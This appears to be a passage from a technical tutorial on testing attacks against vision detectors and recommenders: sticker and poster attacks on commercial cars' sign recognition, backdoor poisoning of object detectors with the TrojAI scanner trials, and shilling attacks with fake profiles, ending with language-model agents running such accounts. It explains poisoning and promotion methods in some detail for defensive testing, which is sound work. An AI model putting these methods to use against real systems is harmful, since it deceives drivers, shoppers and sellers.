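
### Two successes in 30 combinations

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. A rate of 6.67% equals two successes in 30, so the two combinations that worked did so in every run.

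Three attacks, each run on two surrogate models, give six stickers for each sign. If all four cars had recognised both signs, there would have been 48 combinations of car and sticker. A total of 30 matches five pairs of car and sign, which may be because commercial systems differ in the signs they support.

The average attack success rate of 6.67% is not representative of any of the cars. The rate was zero for most of the tested functions and 100% for an affected function with the right sticker, so a buyer would need the result for a particular car and sign. Wang and colleagues note that some commercial functions were much more vulnerable than academic detectors to attacks prepared on a surrogate model.

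Results for the FTE attack show how misleading a test on one car can be. The University of Maryland article *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, which covers the original work, includes pictures of the attack hiding a 40 speed-limit sign from a brand-new vehicle. Wang and colleagues found that FTE didn't work on any of their four cars. Both results can be correct, but the first is weak evidence that FTE works on cars in general.

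### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was a major reason for the failures. To test this, they showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car kept displaying the sign. They call this spatial memorization. Once the system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car no longer needs to react to it, for instance because the car has passed that location.

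This design makes sense even without attackers, because a passing truck can block the camera's view of a sign that the driver still has to obey. It also makes hiding attacks harder, since a sticker that hides the sign at 10 metres is useless if the car has already detected the sign at 25 metres.

An appearing attack can succeed with a single false detection, because the car stores the false sign in memory the same way it stores a real one.

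Suppose a car has ten separate opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, and the result of each is independent of the others. If a hiding attack works 90% of the time at each moment, the chance that it works at all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If an appearing attack works only 10% of the time at each moment, the chance that it works at least once is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The attack with the far better component-level rate is therefore about half as likely to succeed against the car. Other rates give similar contrasts:

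| Success at each moment | Hiding: success at all ten | Appearing: success at one or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 10% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

A hiding attack needs a success rate of about 93% at each moment to succeed in half of all drives, while an appearing attack needs about 7%.

### The new measures

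The usual measure averages an attack's success rate over the whole approach. Wang and colleagues show that this average can mislead when a car memorizes the signs it detects. In their example, an attack always fails on the first stretch of road and always works on the second, so its average is 50% whether the goal is to hide a sign or make one appear. With memorization, the hiding attack succeeds in 0% of drives because the car detects the sign on the first stretch, while the appearing attack succeeds in 100%.

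Their own measures start from success rates for separate stretches of the approach, since a sticker may work better at some distances than at others. They then divide the approach into memorization segments. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs at least time $t$ to memorize a detected sign, each segment has length $vt$, and an approach of length $d$ contains about $m = d/(vt)$ of them. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, while an appearing attack has to succeed in only one. If the segments are independent and the success rates in segment $j$ are $h_j$ for hiding and $a_j$ for appearing, the rates for the whole approach are

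$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

The car's speed affects both results. In an invented example, a car approaches a sign from 30 metres away at 10 metres per second, and the memorization time is 0.1 seconds. The approach then has 30 segments, and a hiding attack that works 99% of the time in each segment succeeds in about 74% of drives. At half the speed there are 60 segments, and the attack succeeds in only about 55% of drives. A test report that omits the driving speed therefore leaves out a factor that can change the result considerably.

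### Where independence fails

Treating a printed sticker's results at different distances as independent is a strong assumption, because the sticker, the light and the camera stay the same throughout a drive. A sticker that works at 10 metres will probably work at 9 metres too.

Suppose a hiding attack depends entirely on the weather, so that it works at all ten moments in 90% of drives and at none in the rest. The rate per moment is still 90%, but the attack hides the sign at all ten moments in 90% of drives, not the 35% expected if the moments were independent. If the attack instead fails at exactly one randomly chosen moment in every drive, the rate per moment is again 90%, but the attack never hides the sign for all ten.

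A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten moments could therefore succeed overall from 0% to 90% of the time. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment could succeed 10% to 100% of the time. On a road, success at one moment seems likely to go with success at the next, in which case simple multiplication underestimates the success rate of hiding attacks and overestimates that of appearing attacks.

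Even so, a hiding attack's success rate over a whole drive can't be higher than its rate at its worst moment, and an appearing attack's can't be lower than its rate at its best moment, so the two-stretch example doesn't depend on independence. To get an exact figure, a tester has to record whether the attack succeeded in each complete drive, because pooling the images from all drives loses this information.

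### Older attacks under the new measures

Wang and colleagues applied their measures to published attacks on academic detectors. White-box hiding attacks had a success rate of about 56% under the old measure and at most 6.6% under the new one. For hiding attacks transferred from a surrogate, the new rate was about 13%. (The two figures probably cover different sets of attacks, since an attacker who knows more should not do worse.)

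The laboratory figure of 51.6% and the 6.67% for commercial cars differ in both target and measure, because the second counts complete approaches instead of separate images. If the figures cover similar attacks, the change of measure alone accounts for most of the drop, from 51.6% to 13%. The remaining difference, between 13% and 6.67%, is between four and two successes in 30 combinations, which could be chance.

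This is consistent with the suspected memorization but does not prove it. The attack could also have failed because the sticker never fooled the car's detector, and the dashboard would look the same either way. Telling the two explanations apart requires the detector's output for each image, which probably only the manufacturer or its supplier has.

The new measures also changed how attacks compare. In one earlier paper that proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack, hiding could look easier under the old measure, but it was much harder at system level. Some refinements raised the old success rate by more than 20% but the new one by only 1%, so researchers who relied on the old measure could work on improvements that make almost no difference to a car.

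### An appearing attack on two cars

The hiding tests did not address the other half of the prediction, that appearing attacks should be easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack on two commercial cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two of these researchers had also worked on the hiding study, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

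The DiffSign attack uses an image generator to design a poster that people see as street art or an advertisement but a detector recognises as a particular road sign. The test posters measured 60 by 60 centimetres. One imitated a 5 km/h speed-limit sign and another a "Children Crossing" sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

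Each car drove past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. After every run, the researchers moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, a false sign stored in the first run could have counted as a success in the next nine.

The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, which shows that an appearing attack can work reliably on commercial cars. But it is weak evidence that memorization makes such attacks easier, because the speed-limit poster left little room for improvement. In separate recordings made with a camera and the surrogate detector, it had already worked in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day. The stop-sign poster at night would have been a better test, because it worked in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues expect this poster to reach 100% on a system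 with memorization, but they did not try it on the cars.

Appearing attacks are also easier to deliver than hiding attacks, because they don't require access to a real sign. An attacker can put the poster on a billboard or the back of a van. To hide a sign, an attacker has to put a sticker on the sign itself, where a routine inspection can find it.

Some of the defences that did well against patches on people did badly against traffic-sign attacks. NutNet, which had the highest average score in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44% but made the detector miss 96% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

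### From the display to the brakes

A sign shown on the dashboard is closer to causing harm than a detector's box, but the car still has to act on it. Ma and colleagues tested whether it would in a driving simulator. DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while three older appearing attacks caused none. One of these, the appearing version of SIB, had succeeded in 98.6% of digital tests on its own surrogate detector.

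They attribute this to distance. In their outdoor recordings, SIB worked only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres. In the simulation, the car detected the older attacks too late for them to affect its decision. An appearing attack needs only one successful moment, but that moment has to come early enough for the car to respond.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks could make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time and still not affect a complete driving system, which also includes tracking, planning and control. The paper calls for tests on real hardware in a closed loop, where the car's reaction changes what its camera sees next.

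End-to-end results can also include harmful outcomes that the attack did not cause. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), simulated pedestrians carried patches meant to make a car detect a stop sign. The pedestrians themselves slowed the car and helped bring it to a halt, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the driving agent reported a stop sign during the stop.

### How far the results reach

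Four car models is a large sample for this kind of research, but it is small relative to the car market. Keeping the models anonymous protects the manufacturers, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same cars and owners from finding out whether their car is affected. The tests covered two sign types in bright sunshine, so they don't show what happens in rain or at night.

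The attackers in the hiding tests were also weaker than some real ones might be. They prepared the stickers on public detectors and could not adjust them to the car. Someone who owned the same model of car could show its camera hundreds of stickers, check the dashboard after each one and keep the sticker that worked best. Each trial would take time because the car's memory has to be clear first, but the attacker would no longer have to hope that a sticker made on a public detector also worked on the car. The 28 failures are good evidence about three published attacks but much weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could achieve.

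Wang and colleagues informed the companies whose cars they had tested but report no reply. The university's press release, UC Irvine (2025), quotes no manufacturer either. It says that cheap stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause speeding or unintended braking. It mentions that memorization makes hiding a sign harder, and quotes Wang as saying that memorization makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected." But it omits the 28 combinations that had no effect, so someone who read only the release would probably overestimate how often the hiding attacks worked.

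Independent repetitions of the hiding test on commercial cars are hard to find, and not all newer attacks have been tested on cars. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), for example, placed an infrared display in front of real stop and speed-limit signs at distances of 5 to 20 metres and measured the effect on sign classifiers. A classifier processes one image at a time, so these results don't show whether a car with spatial memorization would still have displayed the right sign.

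### Testing a product that keeps its detections

A tester has to find out whether a product keeps detections in memory, and for how long, before using the attack success rate on a component to estimate the product's risk. With memory like that in these cars, the average rate per image tends to overstate the risk that an attack will hide a real sign and understate the risk that it will make a fake one appear. Reporting the average more precisely, which is the usual remedy, would not correct either error.

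The shopping assistant in its original form takes one photo and forgets it, so a rate per photo is appropriate. That changes if the shop adds a live camera view and the app keeps the first brand label it finds. The maker of the imitation shoe would then need only one wrong frame. If the detector called the shoe Brand A in 2% of frames, and the frames were independent, a customer who pointed the phone at it for 30 frames would get the wrong label about 45% of the time:

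$$1-0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

Successive frames from a phone are very similar, so the real figure would probably be lower. The tester could measure it by filming the shoe 200 times, restarting the app before each clip, and counting the clips in which the assistant names Brand A. The earlier threshold of 20 failures in 200 photos would become 20 in 200 clips, which is stricter because the detector has many chances to make the mistake in each clip.

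## Finding planted behaviour in an object detector: the TrojAI programme

The stickers and posters in the car tests had to mislead models that the attacker had no part in making. Someone who can tamper with a detector before it goes into use has an easier task, because they can choose a sticker first and then train the detector to respond to it as they want. The supplier of the shopping assistant's ready-made detector is in this position, and could train it to miss any shoe photographed with a yellow sticker.

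### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes the labels of those images to the output they want. Training then proceeds as usual, and the detector learns the trigger along with its normal task. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, demonstrated four effects that an attacker can achieve in this way. The label of a training image is a list of boxes with their classes, so each effect needs a different edit to the list:

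- To create a false object, the attacker puts the trigger at a random place in the image and adds a box of the chosen class around it.
- To make the detector misclassify one object, they put the trigger in the corner of that object's box and change the box's class.
- To make it misclassify every object, they put a single trigger in the corner of the image and change the class of every box.
- To make an object vanish, they put the trigger on it and delete its box.

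The main experiments used a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the chosen class. The table gives component-level results for Faster R-CNN detectors trained on poisoned COCO photos.

| Effect | Share of images poisoned | Trigger size in pixels | mAP@50 without trigger | Attack success rate | Success rate after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 10% | 9 × 9 | 38.6 | 95.4% | 93.8% |
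| One object misclassified | 30% | 29 × 29 | 36.1 | 62.8% | 18.1% |
| All objects misclassified | 30% | 49 × 49 | 35.3 | 47.4% | 13.9% |
| Vanished object | 20% | 29 × 29 | 36.9 | 80.0% | 63.0% |

A false object is the easiest effect to plant because the detector only has to memorise the trigger pattern. Making a person vanish is harder because the detector has to learn that the trigger overrides all other visual evidence of that person. A trigger could also hide someone by covering part of them, but the same triggers made clean detectors miss fewer than 5% of people.

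For the last column, Chan and colleagues trained the poisoned detectors further on a clean dataset, PASCAL VOC, as a company might do with a downloaded model. The attacks that create false objects or make real ones vanish mostly survived this, but the misclassification attacks did not, which Chan and colleagues attribute to classes that look different in the two datasets. The class "tv", for example, includes computer monitors in one dataset and only televisions in the other. After the extra training, the trigger made the detectors label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of TVs.

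### A stress test and an acceptance test

Two tests for poisoning are easy to confuse because both involve triggers and poisoned detectors. In a poisoning stress test, a team attacks a copy of its own training data to find out how much of the data an attacker would need to control. In an acceptance test, a team has to decide whether a finished detector supplied by somebody else contains a backdoor.

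Suppose the shop trains its own detector on 50,000 photos, 1,000 of which came from sellers. To stress-test it, the team chooses an effect and a trigger, poisons 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the photos in separate copies of the dataset, and trains a detector on each copy and on the clean data. It then plots mAP on clean photos and the attack success rate on photos with the trigger, both against the share of poisoned photos. If the success rate reaches 80% at 0.5%, an attacker needs only 250 poisoned photos, a quarter of what the sellers supply. If it is still near zero at 5%, the sellers can't make this particular attack work, because they supply only 2% of the photos.

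Clean mAP may barely change as the share of poisoned images grows. In one experiment by Chan and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the images made 37.2% of sheep vanish from the detector's output, with a clean mAP of 77.1. Poisoning 20% made 67.3% of people vanish, with a clean mAP of 76.7. These results are for different classes, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a small share of poisoned images can do harm.

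A stress test requires the training data and a trigger that the team has chosen. A team that buys a detector has neither, so it can't measure the attack success rate directly. It must infer whether a trigger exists from the model's parameters and perhaps a few clean photos.

### Why a clean benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark score depends only on the detector's output for the benchmark's photos. Two detectors that return the same boxes for all of those photos get the same score, even if one of them detects nothing when a yellow sticker is in the image.

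Adding random stickers to the test photos would hardly help find a trigger. The smallest trigger in the table has 81 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be $2^{81}$ possible patterns (about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$). Detectors often respond to patterns that merely resemble the trigger, so a tester would need to try fewer than that, but still too many to be practical.

A tester who looks only at mAP can miss a trigger's effect even when they know the trigger, just as they can miss the effect of a patch that hides a single class. When Chan and colleagues put the trigger on every person in the COCO test photos, AP for "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2, but mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

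Some backdoors do lower the clean score, though a buyer may have no way of noticing. *BadDet+* (2026) presents a stronger attack that made objects vanish in about 97% to 98% of cases on three types of detector. On Faster R-CNN, clean mAP fell by only 0.9 points, from 37.0 to 36.1. On DINO, a detection transformer, it fell from 50.4 to 44.4. A team that had trained its own clean DINO would notice a loss of six points. A buyer would see only a detector with a score of 44.4, which is better than the clean versions of the other two. (An older attack in the same comparison cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 20.4, which any buyer would question.)

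### How TrojAI tested for backdoors

The largest trial of acceptance tests was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumed scenario, in which a buyer has outsourced the making of a model and must check it on delivery. NIST and its partners made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. Research teams wrote software to identify the models with backdoors. Such software is often called a detector, but it is called a scanner here to avoid confusion with the object detectors it examines.

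Two rounds of the programme covered object detection. The public part of the 2022 round, in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, consists of 144 detectors, half of which are poisoned, trained on COCO photos. The harder 2023 round used three types of detector (the one-stage SSD, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR), according to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*. Some learned to find invented traffic signs pasted into street scenes, and others learned from aerial photographs. For both rounds, the programme started with public, pre-trained detectors and did the poisoning in later training.

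The 2023 triggers could change an object's class, delete its box, add a false box, or shift a box sideways or vertically by its own size. (NIST calls the deletions "evasion", although they result from poisoning.) Some triggers worked only in the right colour, shape or texture, or only at a certain place on the object. NIST also added triggers of the wrong kind to training images, and added triggers to the clean models' training data, without changing the labels in either case. A scanner therefore couldn't identify a poisoned model just by finding that it had been trained on odd coloured shapes.

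According to the final report, the teams received 121 of the models from 2023 to practise on, along with the answers and pictures of the triggers. They then sent their scanners to NIST, which ran them on 185 hidden models without a network connection. A scanner had ten minutes per model, and each model came with 20 clean images. NIST kept another 180 models in reserve to check whether the teams had tuned their scanners to the hidden test.

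### Scoring the scanners

For each model $i$, a scanner returned a probability $p_i$ that the model contained a backdoor. NIST initially ranked the scanners by cross-entropy, where $y_i$ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower cross-entropy is better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 gets about 0.69. The penalty for a wrong answer grows with the scanner's confidence. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of containing a trojan adds 2.3 to the sum, while 0.99 adds 4.6, although both lead to the same wrong decision. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

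The programme later made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main measure. The ROC curve plots the share of poisoned models a scanner catches against its rate of false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the scanner scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Round | Method | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
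| 2022 | Trigger inversion | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 2023 | Trigger inversion | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | Weight analysis | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's parameters, such as averages and eigenvalues, without running the model on any images, and trains a classifier on them to separate clean from poisoned models. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on some of the programme's malware-detection and reinforcement-learning models, but on object detectors its cross-entropy was barely better than that of predicting a probability of 0.5 for every model. Reese and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to detect in larger models because many tiny changes to the parameters can add up to a strong response to the trigger.

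### Reconstructing a trigger with ODSCAN

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a pattern that would set off a backdoor. The most successful version for object detectors was ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. Scanners designed for image classifiers took an average of 50 hours per detector, 300 times the limit, because they had to search through so many combinations of classes and boxes. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ways to turn one class into another. ODSCAN reduces the search as follows:

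1. It runs the detector on a few clean images and picks the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to connect, for example "cat" as the victim and "dog" as the target.
2. It pastes a candidate trigger near the victim objects and adjusts it for a few steps to raise the confidence in the target class in all of the detector's boxes.
3. It checks which boxes now have unusually high confidence in the target class and continues with only those, repeating the selection as the search goes on.
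4. It tests the finished trigger on the clean images. If the trigger changes enough objects with enough confidence, ODSCAN reports a backdoor.

In simplified form, the search in the second and third steps is

$$\min_{P,M}\; -\sum_{b\in B}\ln p_b\left(t \mid (1-M)\odot x + M\odot P\right)$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $P$ is the colours of the trigger, $M$ is a mask that determines where the trigger covers the image, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. $B$ is the set of currently selected boxes, and $p_b(t)$ is the confidence of box $b$ in the target class $t$. ODSCAN restricts the mask to a polygon but lets the search change the polygon's shape. This matters because many poisoned detectors respond only to one specific pattern, and an unrestricted search could produce a faint change to the whole image that resembles no real trigger.

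ODSCAN's main difficulty is that searching for a trigger is almost the same as searching for an adversarial patch. Even a clean detector has patches that mislead it more than half of the time, while the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from poisoned detectors are inexact and often succeed in only 50% to 70% of cases. ODSCAN therefore also compares the confidence of the boxes before it decides whether a detector is poisoned. On 594 models from the two rounds, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

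Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that arise without an attacker "natural Trojans". They can come from shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and they caused false alarms throughout the programme. Such an alarm is an error if the question is whether the supplier is honest, but it may still be useful to the shop, since an imitator could print the patch that the scanner found.

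ODSCAN scans for patches because an attacker can attach one to a physical object but cannot easily change the colours of a whole scene. That assumption is reasonable for a detector in a car. But the shopping assistant accepts uploaded files, and anyone can apply a colour filter to a photo first, so its developers would need a scanner that also covers filters.

### From an AUC to a decision about one detector

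A buyer needs to know whether one particular detector is poisoned, and a scanner with an AUC of 0.93 can still give the wrong answer. It could flag 85% of poisoned models and 15% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where half of the models were poisoned, 85% of the flagged models would then contain a backdoor.

Backdoors are presumably much rarer among the detectors that companies download. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 have one. The scanner would flag 85 of those 100 and 1,485 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged detectors would be poisoned. A pass would be more informative, lowering the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%. A buyer could sensibly treat a flag as a reason to investigate or choose another supplier, but not as proof of sabotage.

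These figures also hold only if the scanner works as well on the buyer's model as it did on NIST's. The teams could practise on more than 100 detectors made in the same way as the hidden ones, but no buyer can do this. When NIST ran scanners from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many did well only in their own round, though one team's later scanners generalised better. Reese and colleagues found that scanners worked on different model types but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the properties of the trigger.

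### Newer attacks and defences

The object-detection rounds ended in 2023, and attackers have since developed attacks that violate some of the rounds' assumptions. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that ODSCAN fails when an attack does not link a specific victim class to a specific target class. The paper also describes Detector Collapse, an attack in which a single backdoor can create, misclassify and remove objects across an entire scene. This seems to be the kind of attack that ODSCAN misses. The paper's method examines the detector's boxes before non-maximum suppression.

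Other researchers have made triggers more practical. *DETOUR* (2026) compares attacks by whether the trigger works from several viewpoints and anywhere in the image. An attacker needs both properties if the trigger is a sticker that other people will photograph.

A shop that can't be sure about a detector can also check each photo while the detector is in use. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, says that adding noise or other disturbances to a photo usually changes a clean detector's boxes, while a box caused by a trigger tends to stay the same. Chan and colleagues built an early filter of this kind, Detector Cleanse, and tested it on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images. Against attacks that make objects vanish, its most accurate setting judged 88.6% of images correctly, with 9.0% listed as misses and 2.4% as false alarms. These figures add up to 100%,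 so the misses are apparently a share of all 1,000 images, which would mean that 90 of the 500 poisoned images, or 18%, got through.

A defender can also repair a suspect detector without first determining whether it has a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method for a defender who has only the detector and a small clean dataset, and does not know the attacker's goal. The defender generates images that make the detector misclassify or miss objects, then trains it to handle them correctly. This reduced attack success more than methods borrowed from image classification did, with competitive accuracy on clean photos.

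TrojAI also ran repair rounds, although for image classifiers and language models and not for object detectors. It scored a repair by its "fidelity":

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 8% and accuracy from 90% to 85%, its fidelity is $0.9 \times 0.944 \approx 0.85$. Computing fidelity requires knowing the trigger, so researchers can use it to rank repair methods in a trial, but the shop can't use it to check whether a repair has worked on its own detector. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Repairing a clean model also lowers its accuracy somewhat.

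### Records of origin

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine testing with careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, and monitoring in use. In one attack they considered, an attacker downloads a popular model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. If the original publisher has released a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file), users can check it against the hash of their own copy and see that the files differ, even if they know nothing about the trigger.

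A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the publisher computed the hash. It offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. To cover those cases, the shop needs a record of which datasets and versions the publisher used for training, and who could edit them.

Poisoned training data can contain evidence that the finished parameters conceal. To make shoes vanish in the way Chan and colleagues describe, an attacker has to leave photos in the dataset that clearly show a shoe but have no box around it. A person who checks a sample of the labels might find these, particularly if they all contain the same sticker. If 1% of 50,000 photos are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

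$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The checker still has to recognise the missing box as suspicious, because unpoisoned datasets also contain labelling mistakes. Reese and colleagues note that attackers can poison image classifiers without any visibly wrong labels, so a sample that looks clean doesn't prove that the dataset is unpoisoned.

With the data, the shop could run its own stress test, or train a new detector from a source it trusts and compare the two. If somebody later discovers that a public dataset was poisoned, the shop can also use the record to identify which of its detectors to withdraw. Records are least useful against insiders, who may be able to change the data and the record together, and for datasets gathered from the web, which are too large for anyone to check in full.

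## Pushing an item up a recommender's list

A shop that downloads a detector can ask for records of the data behind it, but such records help less with a recommender, because anyone with an account adds to the recommender's training data. Researchers call poisoning through fake accounts a shilling attack, and each fake account with its history a fake profile. The attacker usually wants to promote one item, the target, but the same method can push a competitor's item down.

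### A search with a retraining inside it

The attacker has to choose what the fake accounts click on. Accounts that click only on the target have nothing in common with real customers, so they give the recommender little reason to show those customers the target. A fake profile therefore combines the target with items that the intended customers already like. The best combination depends on the model that the next training run will produce, which gives the problem two layers. If $R$ is the real interactions and $\tilde{R}$ the fake ones, the attacker wants

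$$\max_{\tilde{R}}\; \text{HR@}K\left(\theta^{*}(\tilde{R})\right) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(\tilde{R}) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, R\cup\tilde{R})$$

The right-hand part is the shop's ordinary training, which fits the parameters $\theta$ to all the interactions the shop receives. In the left-hand part, the attacker searches for the fake interactions that make the trained model show the target to the most real users.

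HR@K changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Attackers replace it with a smoother loss. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, use

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_{u}\ln\frac{e^{s_{u,t}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{u,j}}}$$

where $s_{u,j}$ is the predicted score of item $j$ for user $u$, and $t$ is the target. The loss falls whenever the target's score rises relative to the scores of the other items, even if the target is still far from the top of the list.

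An exact search would retrain a surrogate recommender after every change to the fake profiles. Wang and Du found that they could keep the surrogate fixed over several batches of profiles and still get comparable results with much less computation.

A tester can use the same shortcut to find good fake profiles, but not to measure what they do. Adding rows to the table has no effect on a model that has already finished training, and a surrogate gives only a prediction of the effect on the real recommender. Running the attack on the live shop would show real customers a manipulated list, take sales from other sellers and leave fake clicks in the data. The tester therefore has to retrain the recommender in a copy of the system:

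1. Copy the interaction data and the training code, including any filter that removes suspicious accounts.
2. Train the recommender on the real data and record the target's HR@K among real test users.
3. Add the fake profiles, run the filter, and train again from scratch with the same settings.
4. Record HR@K for the same real users, leaving out the fake accounts.
5. Repeat both training runs with other random seeds and other target items.

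*CoSimRec* (2026) follows this logic by pairing every attack run with a run that has the same seed, users, items and recommender but no attack. It subtracts the exposure the target would have had anyway and divides the gain by the number of fake interactions. It also simulates what happens afterwards, when people click on what they see and the recommender learns from those clicks, an effect that a single retraining does not capture.

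### IndirectAD and the bridge item

Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of the user base, which is more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to promote an item with only 0.1% and 0.05%. Their attack promotes the target through a second item that the intended customers are more likely to want. They call this a trigger item, by analogy with backdoors, but "bridge item" is a clearer name because no customer's input has to contain it.

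Suppose a seller wants runners to see an unpopular sandal. Runners readily accept recommendations for a certain running sock. The seller uses fake accounts to buy the sock, the sandal and other things that runners buy. The recommender then learns that the sock suits runners and that people who buy the sock also buy the sandal.

To find the bridge item, the attacker trains a surrogate on part of the platform's data and tries one short round of promotion on each candidate. The item whose attack loss falls the most becomes the bridge. The attacker then adjusts the fake profiles with projected gradient descent to lower a combined loss,

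$$L = \alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{bridge}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The projection keeps the profiles valid, since an account has either clicked on an item or not. Trying all 20,679 books as the bridge took about three hours and 24 minutes. Trying only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and preserved 95.5% of the effect, so computing time is hardly an obstacle.

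The attacker does not know the recommender's design or parameters, but has some data from the same platform or a similar one. Mao and colleagues argue that this is realistic because Amazon and Steam data are public. They prepared the attack on half of each dataset, then trained the attacked recommender on the whole dataset. Their surrogate was WRMF, which uses the two lists of numbers described for a common recommender design. They attacked WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, and compared the results with those of an earlier attack that promotes the target directly. The table gives HR@20 for WRMF with a nominal 0.1% share of fake users.

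| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | No attack | Direct attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

The attack also transferred to the neural networks, raising HR@20 on Books from zero to 0.76% for both. The real share of fake users was even lower than the stated one, because Mao and colleagues calculated it from the half of the data that the attacker had. Ten accounts are about 0.05% of all 21,965 users.

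The percentages represent very few people, though. All the Books results in this comparison are multiples of about 0.095%, or one in 1,050, so the 1.14% probably represents 12 hits. The attack was also easier there because the intended customers had similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues chose the customers at random, HR@20 was 0.40%, and with half as many fake users it was 0.01%.

The MovieLens results show why a tester needs several clean training runs. The results table lists the unattacked recommender once for each share of fake users, although it has no fake users. For WRMF, the two clean HR@20 figures are 5.36% and 5.82%, a difference of 0.46 points that comes only from variation between runs. At the lower share, the attack used a single fake account and raised HR@20 by 0.38 points, which is less than the difference between the two clean runs.

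The advantage over the direct attack is uncertain too. In the main comparison on Books with random customers, the direct attack had no effect on WRMF. In a later experiment on detection, apparently with the same dataset, recommender and kind of customers, the direct attack reached 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74% at the higher share of fake users. At the lower share, the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, with overlapping error ranges. The evidence that a bridge item helps is fairly good at the higher share but weak at the lower one, which the paper's headline claim relies on.

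### A coordinated group of agents

IndirectAD fixes all its fake profiles before the attack begins. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents operate the accounts and adjust their behavior during the attack. Websites increasingly allow such agents to rate, review and buy things for people, which could make a group of automated accounts look less unusual.

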